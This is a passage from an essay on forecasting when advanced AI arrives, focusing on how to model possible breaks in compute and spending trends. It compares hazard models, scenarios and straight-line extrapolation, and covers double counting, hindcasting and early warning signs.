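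Errors in a timeline model are probably correlated to some extent. Astral Codex Ten notes that the smaller errors in Cotra's model all went in the same direction as the large error about algorithms. Investors who lose confidence would cut budgets for chips, experiments and researchers together. But some errors should offset each other. When clock speeds stopped rising, for example, designers added cores. A developer facing a shortage of chips also has more reason to look for efficient algorithms, so making every correlation positive would be a mistake.

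A more detailed model also has more inputs to guess. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews models of this kind and concludes that uncertain inputs, such as the share of AI research that AI can automate, largely determine their results. Algorithms are especially hard to forecast because companies keep many of their techniques secret.

The adjustments that modelers make by hand can be larger than the effect of a break. Epoch AI's "direct approach" to timelines tends to overestimate how much compute is necessary, so in its interactive model Epoch AI reduces the requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, by two-sevenths. A requirement of 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰, which brings the date forward by 3.3 years if growth is 0.6 orders of magnitude a year.

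AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) runs many simulations with different inputs, in which growth in compute and staff can slow while AI speeds up research. Eli Lifland then adjusted the results for possible mistakes in the model, moving the median for full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Lifland's previous adjustment had also been toward later dates and had seemed right in hindsight. But by November 2026 Lifland expected full automation of AI research, a harder milestone, in 2027, close to the 10th percentile of the earlier forecast for coding alone. An allowance for unknown errors should therefore widen the range at both ends.

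### Scenarios as conditional forecasts

A forecaster who can't quantify the hazard can instead describe what would happen if a break occurred. Whitfill and colleagues do this for time horizons, assuming that OpenAI's spending follows its plans and that AI can't keep accelerating its own progress without more compute. A conditional forecast can be sound even if its conditions never hold, but in that case it doesn't help predict the date.

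To get a date, someone has to supply probabilities. If scenario $i$ has probability $q_i$,

$$\Pr(T \le t) = \sum_i q_i \Pr(T \le t \mid i).$$

In the illustrative problem, a forecaster might assign a 60% probability to an unbroken trend and 40% to a break after three years. AI then arrives after 6.7 years or 14 years, with a mean of 9.6, almost the same as in the full hazard calculation. The two scenarios are easier to explain than that calculation, but they leave out the possibility of a break next year, which would mean a wait of 18 years.

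The table compares the methods on the illustrative problem:

| Method | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed growth rate | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | No range |
| Random walk, uncertain drift | 4.8 | 6.7 | 10.0 | True growth rate never changes |
| 8% hazard of a slowdown | 6.7 | 6.7 | 17.4 | Little evidence about the hazard |
| Three components, correlation 0.5 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 14.0 | Many uncertain inputs |
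| Two scenarios, 60% and 40% | 6.7 | 6.7 | 14.0 | Probabilities are judgments |

All five methods give the same median, so the choice between them matters mostly to someone who cares about unusually early or late dates. A forecaster can also combine methods, for instance by adding a hazard to the spending component alone.

### Where should the hazard come from?

The record of past hardware trends suggests 0.17 to 0.33 large breaks per trend per decade, or about a 1.7% to 3.3% chance of a large break each year. In the illustrative problem, the 90th percentile is 7.6 years at the low end of that range and about 14 years at the high end, compared with 17.4 years if the annual chance is 8%.

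The evidence can't narrow down the rate of breaks much. If the six breaks in that record were independent and occurred at a constant rate, a 90% confidence interval for the rate would run from 0.4 to 2 times the estimate. But several had common causes, so there were fewer than six independent events. If there were only two, the upper end of the interval would be about 18 times the lower end. Even a perfect count would describe disks, memory and supercomputers rather than spending on AI. Pesaran and colleagues add that we can learn more about the next break from past ones if the trends that followed them were similar. After a break, hardware trends have done different things, from slowing by half to stopping almost completely.

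Physical and financial limits can justify a higher yearly chance of a break than past frequency does. They also conflict with the rule that a trend that has lasted a long time will probably continue. Suppose a forecaster starts with an estimate of 5% a year, weighted as if they had seen one break in 20 years. After another 25 years without a break, the estimate falls to one break in 45 years, or 2.2% a year. Someone applying this rule to clock speeds would have been most confident that the trend would continue in 2004, when chips had almost reached the limit of air cooling. If a trend is using up a fixed resource, the estimated chance of a break should rise as the resource runs out.

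A limit that a forecaster is confident about belongs in the central forecast. For example, spending on AI can't keep growing 70% a year far into the 2030s unless economic growth speeds up enormously. A model that treats this slowdown as a small yearly risk will produce many simulations in which AI budgets are larger than anyone could pay.

Construction lead times help a model estimate when a break in the trend would take effect. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Hyperion data center, with more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, will take four to five years to build and should be ready in late 2029 or 2030. Crusoe, another developer, planned to expand its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts in about two years. Much of the capacity for the next two years is therefore already under construction, so a loss of investor confidence today would mostly affect later years.

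Whether the hazard is constant matters because a late break causes less delay than an early one. If the hazard is 2% a year for two years and 10.6% a year afterward, the chance of a break before 6.7 years stays at 41%, but the 90th percentile falls from 17.4 to 14.8 years. A constant hazard would therefore overstate the delay if a break is less likely in the near future.

### Counting the same break twice

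A forecaster who adds a separate chance of a break in the trend to error bars based on historical forecasts may count some breaks twice. Farmer and Lafond's error bars, for example, already allow for the breaks in their data.

They got an autocorrelation of 0.25 by averaging individual technologies, but chose 0.63 to match the observed errors. If 0.25 is the true value, then by a rough calculation about 23% of the variance in their long-range error bars comes from something other than autocorrelation. Breaks in the trend could account for some or all of that 23%. If they do, a forecaster who keeps the wide error bars and adds a hazard for the same kind of breaks counts that part of the variance twice.

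The problem is worse when the forecaster estimates volatility from a single record that contains a break. Suppose growth averaged 0.6 orders of magnitude a year for ten years and 0.2 for the next ten, with yearly noise of 0.1 in both periods. Someone who pools all twenty years gets a volatility of 0.22, more than twice the true noise, and average growth of 0.4, which matches neither period. Adding a hazard of another slowdown to those numbers would count the first slowdown three times, in the average, the volatility and the hazard.

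One solution is to measure growth and volatility separately within each period and use the hazard to account for all changes between periods. The other is to keep the wide historical error bars and leave out the hazard. The first suits AI compute better, because a forecaster who knows why the trend might break can put the extra risk in the right years and the right component. But the forecaster must also decide which past changes were breaks, which affects both the volatility and the hazard.

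Double counting can also happen without any statistics. OpenAI's spending projections, which Whitfill and colleagues used, already include a slowdown in compute growth after 2028, so a hazard added to that forecast should cover only slowdowns beyond that one. Likewise, if a model already includes shortages of power and money, any years added for "unknown unknowns" should cover only other causes of delay.

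### The case for a straight line

There is a good case for making no allowance for a break. In 2024 Epoch AI recommended growth of 4× to 5× a year as the baseline for training compute, before allowing for bottlenecks or speed-ups. Its latest estimate for frontier language models is still 5× a year. Industry experts who kept adding a slowdown to their forecasts of transistor size were wrong for years.

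A straight line also leaves less room for the forecaster's own views. AI Futures Project guesses that trend extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone, and a hazard picked by judgment is largely intuition. A forecaster who already expects AI to come late can easily find an argument for a hazard of 12% instead of 4%.

Models with breaks don't reliably forecast better in other fields either. *A Comparison of Forecasting Procedures For Macroeconomic Series* found that breaks were important for forecasting in the vast majority of the economic series it examined, but no single model stood out, so knowing that trends break doesn't tell us how to forecast the breaks.

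Allowing for a break makes little difference over a short period. With an 8% hazard, the average shortfall from the straight line in the illustrative problem is 0.06 orders of magnitude after two years, or about 15%. After ten years it is 1.25 orders of magnitude, or a factor of almost 18. The required amount of compute is uncertain by far more than 15%, so a forecaster who expects AI in 2028 can reasonably ignore the hazard. A straight line with no allowance for a break seems hard to defend for a date in the late 2030s.

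As a compromise, Epoch AI's *AI 2030* keeps the straight line as its central forecast but describes the most credible reasons the trend might break before 2030, such as a change in investor sentiment. It checks each input to AI training and argues that all of them could continue on trend until then. A reader who wants to know the chance of a much later date still has to estimate it.

### Testing the model on the past

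To hindcast a hazard model, a forecaster has to estimate the hazard, the growth rate and the volatility from data available at the time of the forecast. For example, a test of a disk price forecast made in 2009 can't use a hazard estimated from data that include the 2010 slowdown. The forecaster repeats this for many dates and trends and checks whether, for instance, the 80% ranges contained about 80% of the outcomes.

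Very wide ranges can pass that test while being useless, so the forecaster should also compare how much probability each method gave to what happened. The comparison should include a straight line with ordinary error bars. If the hazard model does no better than the straight line at ten years, the extra inputs aren't helping. Simulated histories, like those Farmer and Lafond used, show how many misses to expect by chance.

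Epoch AI's 2022 projection can now be partly tested. Its median was 10^25.90 FLOP for 2025 and 10^28.67 for 2030. If those are values for the start of each year, interpolating gives about 1.5 × 10²⁶ for July 2025. Grok 4 came out that month with about 5 × 10²⁶, more than three times the projected value. By mid-2026 the interpolated value had risen to 5.4 × 10²⁶ and Grok 4's was still the largest known run, so the projection looked almost exactly right. Epoch AI had called its figures projections of past trends rather than predictions, and developers may be keeping larger runs secret. A test at one date is also weak evidence about whether the assumed break was sensible, because the earliest scenario puts it around 2030.

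The shortage of past breaks limits every such test. Over ten years, a trend has an 18% chance of breaking if the annual hazard is 2%, a 33% chance if it is 4%, and a 55% chance if it is 8%. Nine independent trends would therefore average 1.6, 3 or 5 breaks. A forecaster with that much data might be able to tell 2% from 8%, but not 2% from 4%, and real hardware trends are not independent.

Artificial data can show how a forecasting method behaves after a break. *SynForecast* (2026) compares forecasts for 300 simulated monthly series with forecasts for copies that are identical except for one sudden jump. The forecasts cover the last 18 months of each series. An automatic smoothing method that used the whole history coped well with jumps six months or more in the past. A neural network that used only the 18 months before the forecast period was barely affected by older jumps but did much worse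 when the jump fell inside that window. A similar test with a change in growth rate instead of a jump could show how many years of new data each method needs before its forecasts recover, but not how often breaks happen.

### Early signs

A warning sign should raise the hazard in proportion to how much more often it appears before breaks than at other times. A hazard of 8% a year implies a 7.7% chance of a break within a year, or odds of 1 to 12. If lenders turn down large data-center projects three times as often in the year before a slowdown as in other years, such refusals should raise the odds to 3 to 12, or a 20% chance. Nobody has enough cases to measure that ratio well, but writing down an estimate keeps a forecaster from treating every alarming headline as decisive. A fall in share prices, for example, is weak evidence that a break is coming, because share prices fall much more often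 than compute trends break.

The most useful signs of a break appear before construction. New orders for chips and power equipment, loan terms, and capital spending compared with operating cash flow can all change a year or more before installed compute does. Lengthening lead times are also a warning, especially if companies start waiting for one project to earn money before ordering the next.

Installed compute and the compute of leading developers need separate charts, because the developers have been growing faster by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If all five grew 4× a year while the total grew 2.6×, they could double their share in about 19 months. Their share can't exceed 100%, so its rise is a reason to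 expect a slowdown even while the developers' own charts show steady growth.

To check whether a trend has already changed, a forecaster can use a Chow test. Fit one line to all $n$ data points on a logarithmic scale, then fit separate lines before and after a possible break. If the sums of squared errors are $Q_0$ for the single line and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ for the separate ones, the test statistic is

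$$F = \frac{(Q_0 - Q_1 - Q_2)/2}{(Q_1+Q_2)/(n-4)}.$$

A large value means that two lines fit much better than one. *TasteVal* (2026) applies the test at every possible date to its measure of AI systems' research taste, a compute multiplier, and finds an upward break in December 2025. The measure doubled every 14 months before then and has doubled every 3 months since (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). A scan like this needs a stricter threshold than a test at one date chosen in advance, because the largest of many values will often be large by chance.

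The scan also required at least three models on each side of the break, so it could not have detected the change as it happened. Confirming a break in hardware takes even longer, because new chip generations arrive less often than new AI models. A lull like the one in price-performance before Nvidia's Blackwell chips can also look like a break. During such a lull, a forecaster should raise the hazard but wait for at least one new chip generation before lowering the growth rate, unless the lull has a known cause that the next generation can't fix.
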